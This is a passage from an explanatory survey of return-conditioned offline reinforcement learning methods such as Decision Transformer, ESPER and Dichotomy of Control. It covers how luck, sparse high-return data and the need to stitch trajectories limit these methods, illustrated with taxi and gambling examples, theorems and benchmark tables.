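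The penalty therefore enforces ordering but not calibration, which has to come from the ordinary training loss. That loss still trains the model to copy the actions that went with each return in the data.

For HalfCheetah, the changes to the requested return have a standard deviation of 15,000 points, more than the gap between the lowest and highest targets in the sweep. Training therefore often compares ordinary requests with ones far outside the data, for which there are no examples to copy.

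The value network trains alongside the model and learns from the actions the model would choose if the requested return were raised. When Yang and Zhang instead froze the network after its initial training, the average error on the medium data rose from 9.2 to 28.0. Most of the increase came at low targets, where the robot often failed within the first few steps and scored almost nothing.

The full method had an average error of 9.0 over the nine datasets, against 21.4 for Decision Transformer. Most of the reduction came from the penalty. In a separate comparison, adding only a small convolution layer, which blends information from neighbouring positions, reduced the error from 21.4 to 19.3. Adding only the penalty reduced it to 12.8, and adding both reduced it to 9.1. RADT still had smaller errors on two of the three Hopper datasets.

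Part of the improvement comes from Q-ALIGN DT reaching higher scores than Decision Transformer did. On HalfCheetah's medium data, Q-ALIGN DT had a best score of 65.3 and an error of 12.4. A model that followed every request exactly up to 65.3, and scored 65.3 on any higher request, would have an error of 11.8. So Q-ALIGN DT seems to follow requests closely up to its best score.

The method still works when the value network's estimates are inaccurate, as long as they rank actions roughly correctly. Adding noise to the estimates lowered the best score on that dataset only slightly. But in mazes that give a reward only for reaching the goal, even the ranking is unreliable. The correlation between estimated values and actual returns was 0.94 on Hopper's medium data and between 0.26 and 0.36 in two of the mazes. Q-ALIGN DT also takes about 38% longer to train than Decision Transformer.

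### From returns to running speeds

Yang and Zhang also tried using the return to control the robot's speed, which a user might want to set. HalfCheetah's usual reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so a lower target return should produce a slower run. In a different benchmark, the robot has to match a given speed between 0 and 3 for 200 steps, and is penalised at each step for the difference between its speed and the given one.

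They took models trained on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data and converted each speed into a target return. Since they couldn't calculate the effort penalty in advance, they tried 40 targets for the slowest speed and 40 for the fastest, kept the best of each, and set the targets for other speeds by linear interpolation. They call this zero-shot transfer, which is accurate in that the model's weights weren't updated, but they needed these trials to choose the targets.

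Q-ALIGN DT averaged −142.3, compared with −764.6 for Decision Transformer and −754.7 for RADT. Two methods trained on the speed-matching task itself scored −121.6 and −273.6. With only five trials at each end instead of 40, Q-ALIGN DT's result fell only to −158.5.

If the target speeds are evenly spread between 0 and 3, a robot that always ran at 1.5 would miss the target by 0.75 per step on average and earn about −150 before effort costs, which is about the same as Q-ALIGN DT's average return. The test clearly shows that Q-ALIGN DT's request can slow the robot down, which the other models managed badly, but the average return alone doesn't show that the robot matches one target speed after another.

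In a longer test with speeds from 4 to 10, Q-ALIGN DT had the best average, −1,638 against −2,218 for RADT and −2,543 for Decision Transformer, but RADT did better at speeds 6, 7 and 8.

### How a higher peak can weaken the request

Several models based on Decision Transformer use value estimates more directly, by pushing every action towards the highest estimated value. Their best scores are higher, but they follow requests less accurately. The table gives averages over the nine datasets. RADT's best score comes from Tanaka and colleagues, and the other figures come from Yang and Zhang.

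| Model | Best score | Error in the sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| RADT | 82.0 | 18.6 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS are the two that push towards the highest value. QT trains on a loss of the form

$$\|\pi(s, R) - a\|^2 - \eta\, Q(s, \pi(s, R))$$

where $\pi(s, R)$ is the action the model chooses under request $R$, $a$ is the recorded action and $\eta$ sets the strength of the push. The first term depends on the request, because different returns went with different recorded actions. The second rewards the same high-value action at every request.

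Imagine that the taxi model's action is how hard to press the accelerator, from 0 to 10. Slow drives in the log used a setting of 2 and fast ones used 6, and the estimated value is highest at 8. If the value falls with the square of the distance from 8, the best setting under this loss is $(a + 8\eta)/(1 + \eta)$:

| Strength of the push, $\eta$ | Setting under a low request | Setting under a high request | Difference |
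|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 1 |

A stronger push brings the high request closer to the best setting, which raises the peak score, but it moves the low request even more, so the difference between them shrinks. On Walker's medium-expert data, QT's error was 63.7. The error would have been about 69 if QT had always got its best score of 112.6, regardless of the request.

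Q-ALIGN DT's penalty is zero in the first row because the settings are already in the right order, so it does not change the model's response to the low request. Yang and Zhang also tried a version that kept rewarding a wider gap in value after the order was right. Hopper's score on the medium data fell from 102.5 to 42.9, and Walker's from 95.1 to 14.3. Yang and Zhang suspect that the extra reward pushed the models towards actions whose values the network estimated badly.

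A model can also use value estimates to match the requested return. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called Doctor that proposes several actions at each step, using targets slightly above and below the one requested. It then takes the action whose estimated value is closest to the request. If a user asks the taxi model for −25 and the candidate actions have estimated values of −31, −26 and −21, Doctor would choose the action valued at −26, while a method that maximizes value would choose the one at −21.

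Pei and colleagues report that this method brought returns closer to their targets on walking-robot data from which they had removed many of the high-return examples. In a simulated medical task, changing the target let one trained model trade better treatment results against a higher risk of side effects. But the method can only choose among the actions the model proposes, so if every candidate is worth about −30, it can't produce a 25-minute drive.

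## High returns that came from luck

The walking-robot simulators always respond to the same action in the same way, so a high return in that data mostly reflects good actions. In many other tasks, a high return can also come from luck, and the label on a trajectory doesn't show how likely its return was.

Suppose the taxi firm's drivers can reach the station by two routes. The ring road always takes 20 minutes. A short cut over a level crossing takes 15 minutes if the barrier is up, which happens on 20% of trips, and 45 minutes if it is down. Drivers can't see the barrier when they choose, and they use the two routes equally often. In 1,000 logged drives, 500 take 20 minutes, 100 take 15 and 400 take 45. If a user asks for a 15-minute drive, the model always chooses the crossing, because every 15-minute drive in the log used it, and the resulting drives average 39 minutes. The 400 slow drives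 don't affect this choice because they are labelled as 45-minute drives.

As Russo puts it, a model that imitates successful trajectories copies their actions but "cannot re-create the luck". Russo's guarantee that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate still holds here if success means a 15-minute drive, and the share of such drives doubles from 10% to 20%. But the average drive gets longer, from 29.5 minutes to 39.

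### The gambling example

The taxi firm could avoid this by asking for a 20-minute drive, which only the ring road provides. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which even a modest request goes wrong. An agent chooses once among three options, which appear equally often in the training data. The safe option always gives a reward of 1. A gamble gives 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third option, a worse gamble, averages −5.

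Suppose the data contain 100 examples of each option. A return of 1 appears in all 100 safe choices and in 50 of the −2.5 gambles. A model asked for 1 therefore gambles 50 / 150 = a third of the time, and its average return is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 \approx -0.17$$

The safe option would have paid 1 every time. With a million examples of each option, the gamble's share would still be a third, because the proportions stay the same. A second round of conditioning, on the model's own choices, would cut the share only to a fifth.

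Paster and colleagues trace the error to the 150 examples that match the request. The gamble wins in all of them. No policy could produce that record in the real environment, so it's a mistake to treat the examples as demonstrations of how to earn 1.

### How large the shortfall can be

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far the average return can fall below the request. They assume unlimited data, a perfectly trained model and Decision Transformer's subtraction loop. Their Theorem 1 states that

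$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

- $f(s_1)$ is the target return in the starting situation $s_1$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the possible starts.
- $J(\pi_f)$ is the average return that the model achieves when given that target.
- $H$ is the number of steps. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the highest possible return is $H$.
- $\epsilon$ limits how random the environment is. In any situation, after any action, the chance of a surprise (a reward or next situation other than the usual one) is at most $\epsilon$.
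- $\alpha$ measures return coverage. From every starting situation, the behaviour policy gets exactly the requested return with a probability of at least $\alpha$.

If $\epsilon$ is zero and the requested return occurs in the data from every starting situation, the model's average return is at least the requested return. The starting situation can be random, because the model receives it as input before acting.

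The $H^2$ arises because a surprise can happen at each of the $H$ steps and can reduce the return by up to $H$. The $1/\alpha$ arises because, when a return is rare, luck can account for a larger share of the trajectories that reach it. If 1% of trajectories contain a surprise and 10% reach the requested return, surprises could account for up to a tenth of those that reach it.

For a task with 10 steps and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 gives a bound of 12. The maximum return is only 10, so the theorem guarantees nothing, even though about 90% of trajectories contain no surprise at all. An $\epsilon$ of 0.001 gives a more useful bound of 1.2. But if only 1% of the logged trajectories reach the requested return ($\alpha = 0.01$), the bound rises to 10.2, which is again above the maximum return. Rare high returns are also a problem when luck plays no part, because the model has few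 examples to learn from.

This is a worst-case bound, and the shortfall will be smaller on many tasks, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that very simple tasks can come close to it. Suppose the only available action gives a return of 1 on 1% of attempts and 0 otherwise. A user who asks for a return of 1 gets 0.01 on average, a shortfall of 0.99. The bound on that shortfall is 1.02.

That model had no better action to take. A second example adds a safe action that always pays 0.99, and the data contain both actions equally often. Only the long shot ever pays exactly 1, so a model asked for 1 always takes it and averages 0.01. Asking for 0.99 instead makes the model take the safe action.

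In their third example, no target return fixes the problem. Every attempt has a return of either 1 or 0. The behaviour policy chooses a good action, which succeeds 99% of the time, on only 1% of attempts. On the other 99%, it chooses a bad action that succeeds 1% of the time. In 10,000 attempts, the good action succeeds on average 99 times out of 100 and the bad one 99 times out of 9,900, so a model asked for a return of 1 chooses each action half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, against 2% for the behaviour policy and 99% for always taking the good action. Asking for 0, the only other return in the data, makes the model choose the bad action almost every time.

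### When a model can meet a request reliably

Paster and colleagues identify which requests a model can meet every time. In their analysis, the label can be any summary of a trajectory, such as its return, its final state or the route a driver took. With unlimited data and a perfectly trained model, the model can reliably produce trajectories with label $z$ if, and only if, at every step

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = p(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, z)$$

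where $h_t$ is the history up to and including the present situation, $a_t$ is the action and $s_{t+1}$ is the next situation. In other words, the label must not reveal anything about how the environment will respond.

A return of −15 fails this test in the taxi example. The barrier is up on 20% of all drives over the crossing, but on every one of those labelled −15. The label "took the crossing" passes because the barrier is up on 20% of the drives with that label too. In a deterministic environment, every label passes because the action determines what happens next.

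An earlier version of the theorem was stated for models that receive only the current situation as input. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample in an environment with no randomness. An agent makes two yes-or-no choices in a row, and each trajectory is labeled by whether the choices match. Among the trajectories labeled "match", yes and no are equally common at both steps, so a model without memory of its first choice picks the second at random and fails to match half the time. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem to require memory of the whole history, though they report that models without memory work well in practice.

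### ESPER: replacing the return with an average

A useful label must pass this test and still distinguish good behaviour from bad. ESPER, the method Paster and colleagues propose, creates such labels in three phases.

1. **Group the trajectories.** A neural network assigns each trajectory to a group, in a way that reflects how the agent behaved but gives no hint of how the environment responded.
2. **Average the returns.** A second network learns the average return of each group.
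3. **Train the policy.** A model trains just as a Decision Transformer does, but each trajectory is labelled with its group's average return in place of its own.

If the first phase worked perfectly on the taxi log, it would group drives by route. Every drive over the crossing would get a label of −39, including those that took 15 minutes, and every ring-road drive would get −20. The best label in the data would then be −20, and a model given that label would take the ring road.

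The first phase is the hardest. The grouping network trains to minimise

$$-w_1 \log p(a_t \mid s_t, I) + w_2 \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t, I)$$

where $I$ is the trajectory's group, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ set the balance between the terms. The first term falls when the group helps to predict the agent's actions. The second falls when the group makes the next situation harder to predict. Meanwhile, another network trains to predict the next situation as well as it can, using the group as a clue, so the grouping network has to remove any clue that would help. Without the first term, it could simply put every trajectory in the same group.

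Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three tasks that involve chance. The first was the gambling example. The second was Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly, except that 20% of the time it fails to place a piece in the rightmost column when it should. Half the training data come from a near-perfect player and half from a player that only drops pieces in that column, which wins if the opponent doesn't block. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The third task was a short version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the player gets a reward of 1 for building a tile worth 128.

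The table shows average returns at each method's best setting, over three training runs. The maximum is 1 in each task.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Return-conditioned feedforward network | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | −0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The gambling scores for the two return-conditioned models are close to the predicted −0.17, given that they varied by about 0.25 between runs. For Connect Four, Paster and colleagues list 0.8 for Decision Transformer in their results table, but their text says it never averaged more than 0.2, which is a win rate of 60%. The feedforward network's score of 0.24 is more consistent with the lower figure. ESPER is ahead either way, but Decision Transformer beat CQL if 0.8 is correct and lost to it badly if the lower figure is.

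ESPER also followed requests more accurately. In the gambling task, users could set its average return anywhere from −5 to 1. In Connect Four it could win or lose on request, and in 2048 its win rate could be set between about 30% and 80%. When Paster and colleagues increased the 2048 data from 5% of the dataset to all 5 million steps, ESPER's results moved closer to its targets, while the return-conditioned model did not improve.

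To test the explanation, Paster and colleagues also trained several versions of ESPER on the gambling task with different settings. The versions whose groups leaked information about the environment's response earned lower returns, as the theorem predicts.

ESPER trains two networks against each other, which can be unstable, and the same data can be grouped in many ways, so results may vary between runs. ESPER also needs a network that can predict the environment fairly well, because a poor one can't detect when a group reveals the outcome of a gamble.

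### Dichotomy of Control: a code for what the agent will do

Yang and colleagues object that ESPER still conditions on a return, though an average one. Two groups of trajectories can have the same average return but contain quite different behavior, so a model given that average might begin with one group's plan and switch to the other's halfway through. Yang and colleagues also point out that ESPER checks only whether a label reveals the next situation, and does not account for randomness in the reward.

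Their method, Dichotomy of Control, conditions on a learned code $z$ that summarises the rest of the trajectory. The code should help to predict the agent's actions, subject to two constraints at every step:

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0$$

MI is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero only when they are independent. Given the history and the latest action, the code therefore can't reveal anything about the reward $r_t$ or the next situation. In practice, training adds a penalty for any information that a separate network can detect, so the constraints hold only approximately.

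A code has no obvious meaning to a user, so a program has to choose one at run time. It samples many codes that are plausible from the starting situation, estimates the average return for each, and gives the model the code with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that these estimates are exactly right if both constraints hold, the training data reflect the real environment, and the networks make no errors.

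If one action pays 100 on 1% of attempts and nothing otherwise, and another always pays 10, a model asked for a return of 100 chooses the first and averages 1. Dichotomy of Control instead conditions the model on a latent code that can record which action the agent took but not whether it won. The method therefore compares estimated average returns of 1 and 10 and chooses the safe action.

The first experiment used a version of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' third example, with 1,000 recorded attempts. Return conditioning and cloning only the successes each picked the good action as often as the bad one. Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result even when the good action made up 10% of the data.

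In the second experiment, FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid of ice and sometimes slips sideways. Yang and colleagues recorded 100 trajectories from a trained player and replaced some of its moves with random ones. With 30% random moves, Dichotomy of Control and Decision Transformer performed about equally well. With 50%, Dichotomy of Control did better at every level of slipperiness. With 70%, Decision Transformer was barely better than plain behaviour cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still did reasonably well.

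The third experiment added noise to the movements of simulated robots. Dichotomy of Control again generally beat Decision Transformer, more clearly on harder robots such as a humanoid. But a simpler method that limits how much the code reveals about the future, controllable or not, also generally beat Decision Transformer, so removing luck from the label may explain only part of the gain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method still can't stitch together good parts of different trajectories.

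### Later tests

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023) retested ESPER on 2048 in *ACT*. Decision Transformer and cloning of the top 10% of trajectories both learned mediocre play, which the team attributes to copying occasional lucky wins. ESPER did better, as it had in the original results. But the team's own method, which labels each action with its estimated advantage, built the 128 tile every time, so ESPER's win rate of about 80% was well below what the data allowed.

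They also repeated Yang and colleagues' test of adding noise to the robots' movements, but left out Dichotomy of Control. When they cloned the top 10% of trajectories, returns fell sharply as training continued, because the model increasingly copied trajectories that had succeeded partly by chance. Decision Transformer held up better, but its returns stayed below those of the advantage-based method.

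According to the survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024), ESPER and Dichotomy of Control both condition on something that predicts the agent's actions but not the environment's behaviour. They need extra networks to find it, so they lose some of the simplicity that made return conditioning attractive.

### How far the usual benchmarks hide the problem

Most of the scores in earlier sections can't reveal this weakness. Paster and colleagues describe the walking robots and the Atari games as deterministic or nearly so, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that none of the standard robot tasks they used has random dynamics. In such tasks, repeating the actions that earned a return will earn the same return or close to it. Yang and colleagues had to add noise to the robots to study luck.

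In ESPER's own tests on the nine standard walking datasets, it averaged 64.2 and Decision Transformer averaged 62.7, with several scores varying by more than 15 points between runs. Similar results are expected because, in a deterministic environment, ESPER can give each trajectory its own group, and the group's average is then that trajectory's return. A comparison on these datasets alone would suggest that ESPER's extra machinery achieves nothing.

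Randomness doesn't always visibly harm performance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* includes a simulation of a shop that prices perishable stock under random demand. When the logged prices were already close to optimal, Decision Transformer earned 96.3% of the best possible average return, a simpler return-conditioned network earned 97.0%, and CQL earned 92.6%. But behaviour cloning earned 96.8%, so the return label added almost nothing.

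When 90% of the logged prices came from random choices, both return-conditioned models fell to 86%, while behaviour cloning stayed above 95%, apparently because it still picked out the most common price in each situation. The survey attributes the return-conditioned models' drop to a shortage of good examples for the requested return. Luck may also have contributed, since high returns in such data would more often come from unusually strong demand, but the simulation can't separate the two explanations.

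A test on warehouse dispatching is similarly hard to interpret. In *Multi-Agent Decision Transformers for Dynamic Dispatching in Material Handling Systems* (2024), goods arrived at random, and the models missed the throughput the researchers requested. It seemed to the researchers that randomness in the recorded decisions did more harm than randomness in the arrivals, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

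For language models, the risk depends on the task. Russo points out that writing text is deterministic in that each chosen token is added to the text so far. If a reply earns a high score from a consistent scorer, the same reply to the same prompt will earn it again, even if the model first wrote it by chance. But an agent that searches the web, negotiates with a customer or runs unreliable software can succeed because a server happened to respond or a customer happened to agree, and a high-reward token on that run would then partly reflect luck. Paster and colleagues expect other agents to be the largest source of such randomness in the real world, so they chose a game against a fallible opponent as one of their tests.

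## Data with few high-return trajectories

A request for a high return can fail even in a deterministic environment, because the training data may contain too few trajectories that show how to achieve it. Suppose every taxi drive passes the same 20 junctions, and drivers take the faster turning at each one half the time. Only about one drive in a million takes the faster turning at all 20. A log of 10,000 drives almost certainly contains no such drive, although it has about 5,000 examples of the faster turning at each junction.

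Having a few excellent drives in the training data is not much better than having none. If only three drives in 10,000 carry an "excellent" token, a model that treats "excellent" exactly like "good" will have almost the same training loss as one that distinguishes them. The model might also link the token to something the three drives shared by chance, such as rain.

### How much data a rare return needs

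Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a second theorem for finite data. It compares a trained model, $\hat\pi_f$, with the ideal model that unlimited data would produce, $\pi_f$:

$$J(\pi_f) - J(\hat\pi_f) \le \frac{C H^2 \sqrt{2L}}{\alpha}$$

- The left side is the average return that the trained model loses relative to the ideal one when both receive the same requests.
- $L$ measures how far the trained model's action probabilities are from the true ones. It is an average over the situations and returns in the data, in the proportions in which they occur.
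- $\alpha$ is return coverage. In every situation $s$, the behaviour policy goes on to get the return requested there, $f(s)$, with a probability of at least $\alpha_f$.
- $C$ limits how unfamiliar the visited situations are. The ideal model reaches no situation more than $C$ times as often as the behaviour policy did.
- $H$ is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1.

The $1/\alpha$ arises because $L$ is an average, so a model can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about a return that is rare in the data. Their theorem about luck required coverage only at the start of a run, but this one requires it in every situation because the model acts on a new return-to-go at each step.

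For a ten-step task with a $C$ of 2 and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, $L$ must be about 0.0000001 to guarantee a loss of at most one point. With an $\alpha$ of 0.01, $L$ must be a hundred times smaller. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' analysis, the guarantee improves only with the fourth root of the amount of data, so offsetting a tenfold drop in coverage takes 10,000 times as much data. They don't know whether the fourth root is the best possible rate. This is also a worst case, and training could require far less data if the network generalizes well from low returns to high ones.

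Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rebalancing Return Coverage for Conditional Sequence Modeling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also find that coverage matters both for expert-level returns and for the whole range of returns that come up as the model runs. They add a module that rebalances the training data. Rebalancing can give rare trajectories more weight in training, but it can't add trajectories that are missing from the data.

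### One trajectory in twenty billion

Coverage can shrink exponentially as a task gets longer. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with four states and a deterministic environment. The behaviour policy chooses with equal probability between a first action that leads to a good state and one that leads to a mediocre state. In either state, the agent can keep collecting rewards until its first wrong action. Each right action gives a reward of 1 in the good state, where the behaviour policy chose it only 10% of the time, and 0.5 in the mediocre state, where it chose it half the time.

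With a horizon of 20 steps, 19 remain after the first choice, so the mediocre place can yield a total reward of at most 9.5 and the good place at most 19.

| Return to reach | Chance from the good place | Chance from the mediocre place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 9 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 262,144 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | Impossible |

If a user asks for a positive return below 10, such as 5, most of the matching examples come from the mediocre place, so the model goes there. The model favours the good place only when the user asks for 10 or more. Given that half the trajectories go to the mediocre place, returns that high occur about once in 20 billion trajectories.

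Yet the right action in the good place appears in one trajectory in 20. A hundred trajectories would contain about five examples, enough for a method that values actions one at a time to learn that the action gives a reward of 1 and can be repeated. The guarantees for value-based methods therefore require the data to cover good actions, but not whole trajectories of them. However, these guarantees rest on less intuitive assumptions about what the value network can represent, and training such networks is often unstable.

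### Tests in a plane, a maze and a hand

Brandfonbrener and colleagues then checked whether neural networks generalize well enough to escape the problem. In their first test, an agent moves a point around a plane with a goal region in the middle. A random walk that drifted towards the top right supplied 100 trajectories of 400 steps. The team compared three reward functions:

| Reward | Points per step | Return-conditioned models |
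|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 in the goal, fading with distance outside it | Did well, but not as well as IQL |
| Sparse | 1 in the goal, 0 elsewhere | Struggled |
| "Ring of fire" | 1 in the goal, −1 in a ring around it, 0 elsewhere | Never achieved a positive return |

Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) is a value-based method. The ring covers a larger area than the goal, so a random walk that finds the goal usually loses more points in the ring than it gains in the goal. A walk that stays far from the centre scores 0, which may well be among the best returns in the data. Conditioning on the best returns would then teach the model to avoid the goal. Under the dense reward, even poor trajectories show which direction is better.

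Their tests on standard datasets show a similar contrast. In the ant-maze data, a four-legged robot wanders through a maze in many directions, and few runs go straight to the goal. On these data, IQL and another value-based method, TD3+BC, clearly beat the return-conditioned models. The pen-human data consist of only 25 demonstrations by people controlling a simulated hand holding a pen. These demonstrations cover few situations but have high returns. Decision Transformer beat IQL on them, and TD3+BC was highly unstable. The value-based methods improved on a version with 5,000 expert trajectories. Return conditioning therefore suits a small set of good but imperfect demonstrations better than a large set of aimless exploration.

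### Two streams of drives that never join

Stitching would get round the shortage of excellent trajectories by assembling one from parts. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show with a two-step example that return conditioning can't do this in general, even with unlimited data. In taxi terms, the log has two streams of drives:

- Drives from the hotel. Half go to a bridge and half go the wrong way. Those that reach the bridge always take the wrong turning there, so every drive from the hotel misses the train.
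- Drives from the airport. All of them cross the same bridge, take the right turning and catch the train.

A taxi with a new passenger at the hotel should go to the bridge and turn right, but no logged drive took that whole route. If the user asks for a return of 1, the model has no examples from the hotel to follow. If the user asks for 0, half the taxis go to the bridge. They have received no reward by then, so there is nothing to subtract from the requested return. It stays at 0, which leads them to take the wrong turn at the bridge, so every taxi misses the train.

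If the user raised the requested return to 1 at the bridge, a model that sees only the current situation would take the correct turn, and half the taxis would catch the train. Decision Transformer would still have no example to follow, because its input includes the start of the drive, and every logged drive from the hotel took the wrong turn at the bridge.

Value-based methods solve the problem by working backwards one step at a time:

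$$Q(s, a) = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The value of an action $a$ is its immediate reward plus the value of the best action $a'$ in the situation $s'$ that follows. The airport drives show that the right turning at the bridge is worth 1, so the bridge is worth 1. The road from the hotel to the bridge is then also worth 1, and the other road is worth 0. The calculation doesn't depend on where a drive began, so it can use the airport drives to choose a road at the hotel.

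The team added a wall to the moving-point task to test whether a neural network could still stitch trajectories by generalizing. In an easy dataset, some trajectories went up from the starting area and others went from the left side to the goal. The feedforward return-conditioned network did almost as well as the value-based methods, while Decision Transformer failed completely and kept going up. The feedforward network also failed on a harder dataset, which added trajectories that went right from the starting area. It had succeeded on the easy dataset by copying the most common first move, which happened to be the right one. TD3+BC also struggled on the harder dataset.

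### Relabelling returns with estimated values

One repair is to put the estimated values into the labels. Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, first train CQL on the data. They then go through each trajectory from end to start and recalculate its returns-to-go:

$$\hat R_t = r_t + \max\big(\hat R_{t+1},\ \hat V(s_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $\hat V$ is the estimated value of a situation. If it is higher than the return the trajectory went on to earn, it replaces that return in the label. In a drive that started at the hotel and reached the bridge, the first action's label rises from 0 to 1, because the bridge is worth 1. The wrong turn at the bridge keeps its label of 0. A Decision Transformer trained on these labels and conditioned on a return of 1 would leave the hotel in the correct direction. At the bridge it would still have to generalize, because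 relabelling adds no example of a drive that starts at the hotel and takes the correct turn there.

In a small grid world, Yamagata and colleagues removed the near-optimal runs from 100 random ones. Decision Transformer scored 15.9, CQL 40.0 and the relabelled model 42.2. They also used mazes that the benchmark's makers designed to test stitching, with a reward only at the goal:

| Maze | CQL | Decision Transformer | Relabelled | Relabelled with discounting |
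|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 94.7 | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| Medium | 41.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| Large | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 |

The last column corrects for a mismatch between CQL's values and the undiscounted returns. CQL discounts later rewards slightly, so its values tend to be lower, and the relabelling often keeps the original return. The team fixed this by discounting the returns as well, though they used a different discount for the large maze.

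They also removed the best trajectories from a Hopper dataset. CQL outperformed the best remaining trajectory at every stage, while Decision Transformer never did. With the top 40% or 50% removed, the relabelled model came close to CQL.

The labels depend on the accuracy of the value estimates. Because the formula keeps whichever figure is higher, it passes overestimates into the labels and discards many underestimates. On one Walker dataset with the reward moved to the end, CQL overestimated most values, and relabelling cut Decision Transformer's score from 51.6 to 29.6. More cautious estimates raised it only to 46.9. Relabelling didn't help on the walking robots with ordinary rewards, where the average score was 53.6 with it and 55.6 without it.

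### Forgetting a bad start

The history in the model's input causes the other half of the problem at the bridge. In *Elastic Decision Transformer*, Wu, Wang and Hamaya (2023) train the model to estimate the highest return that followed a given stretch of history in the data. At each step, a program compares the estimates for histories of different lengths and keeps the length with the highest estimate. At the bridge, the model would estimate 0 with the hotel in its input and 1 with only the bridge, so the program would drop the earlier part of the drive and the model could take the right turning.

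At the hotel itself, though, the highest return in the log is 0 at any history length, so nothing steers the taxi to the bridge. It would reach the bridge half the time by copying the log, and it would get five such decisions in a row right only 3% of the time.

On six walking and running datasets, the Elastic Decision Transformer averaged 63.4, against 52.5 for Decision Transformer and 66.7 for IQL. Its largest gains over Decision Transformer were on the medium-replay data, where scores rose from 61.9 to 89.0 on Hopper and from 43.3 to 74.8 on Walker. With its history fixed at 20 steps, it averaged 56.1, so about a third of the improvement came from other changes, such as a different way of choosing the target.

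### Adding goals from other trajectories

Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, treat stitching as a problem of generalizing to new combinations of start and goal. Their experiments mostly condition on a goal instead of a return. For example, a driving log may include drives that start at a hotel and drives that end at a station, but none from the hotel to the station. Recording more drives from the same drivers won't add one.

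Their repair creates the missing pairs as training examples:

1. A program sorts all the situations in the data into clusters of similar ones.
2. It takes a training example, such as "from the hotel, take this road to reach the bridge".
3. It finds another trajectory that passes through the same cluster as the goal, such as an airport drive over the bridge.
4. It replaces the goal with a later point on that trajectory, which gives "from the hotel, take this road to reach the station".

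Ghugare and colleagues found that the standard maze datasets were a poor test because most of the start-and-goal pairs used for testing also appeared in training. This may explain why the goal-conditioned networks of Emmons and colleagues did well in mazes. On new datasets without this overlap, both Decision Transformer and the feedforward network performed poorly, and the extra examples helped each on five of six tasks. Ten times as much data barely improved Decision Transformer, and adding layers had no effect.

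One of their tasks does use returns. The agent earns 1 for each of two keys, but it collected only one in every recorded run, and the user asks for a return of 2. Across this task and three others with image input, the added examples helped the feedforward network on all four and Decision Transformer on three.

The method depends on a good measure of similarity. Two points on opposite sides of a wall can be close in a straight line, so a program may link trajectories that no robot could join. In *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found that a Decision Transformer trained this way reached the goal in a medium maze but often produced paths that crossed walls.

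### Whether the repairs stitch

In the paper on SlimDT, Wang and colleagues write that relabelling, adaptive history and similar methods let Decision Transformer combine fragments of poor trajectories into near-optimal policies. The ant-maze results that Lei and colleagues list are much less encouraging:

| Ant-maze data | CQL | IQL | Decision Transformer | Elastic DT | Reinformer | GCReinSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
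| U-shaped | 94.8 | 84.0 | 64.5 | 67.8 | 84.4 | 80.1 |
| U-shaped, diverse | 53.8 | 79.5 | 60.5 | 58.3 | 65.8 | 67.2 |
| Medium, play | 80.5 | 78.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.2 | 49.0 |
| Medium, diverse | 71.0 | 83.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 51.7 |
| Large, play | 34.8 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 38.2 |
| Large, diverse | 36.3 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 30.2 |

*Reinformer* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) predicts the highest return that the data support and uses it as the target. Like the Elastic Decision Transformer, it would find no return above 0 at the hotel. GCReinSL, Lei and colleagues' method, conditions on the highest estimated value instead. In their version of the two-stream example, the first action towards the shared point has a value of one half, because half the trajectories through that point reach the goal. However, their estimator trains on outcomes from single trajectories, so it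 has to generalize to arrive at that value.

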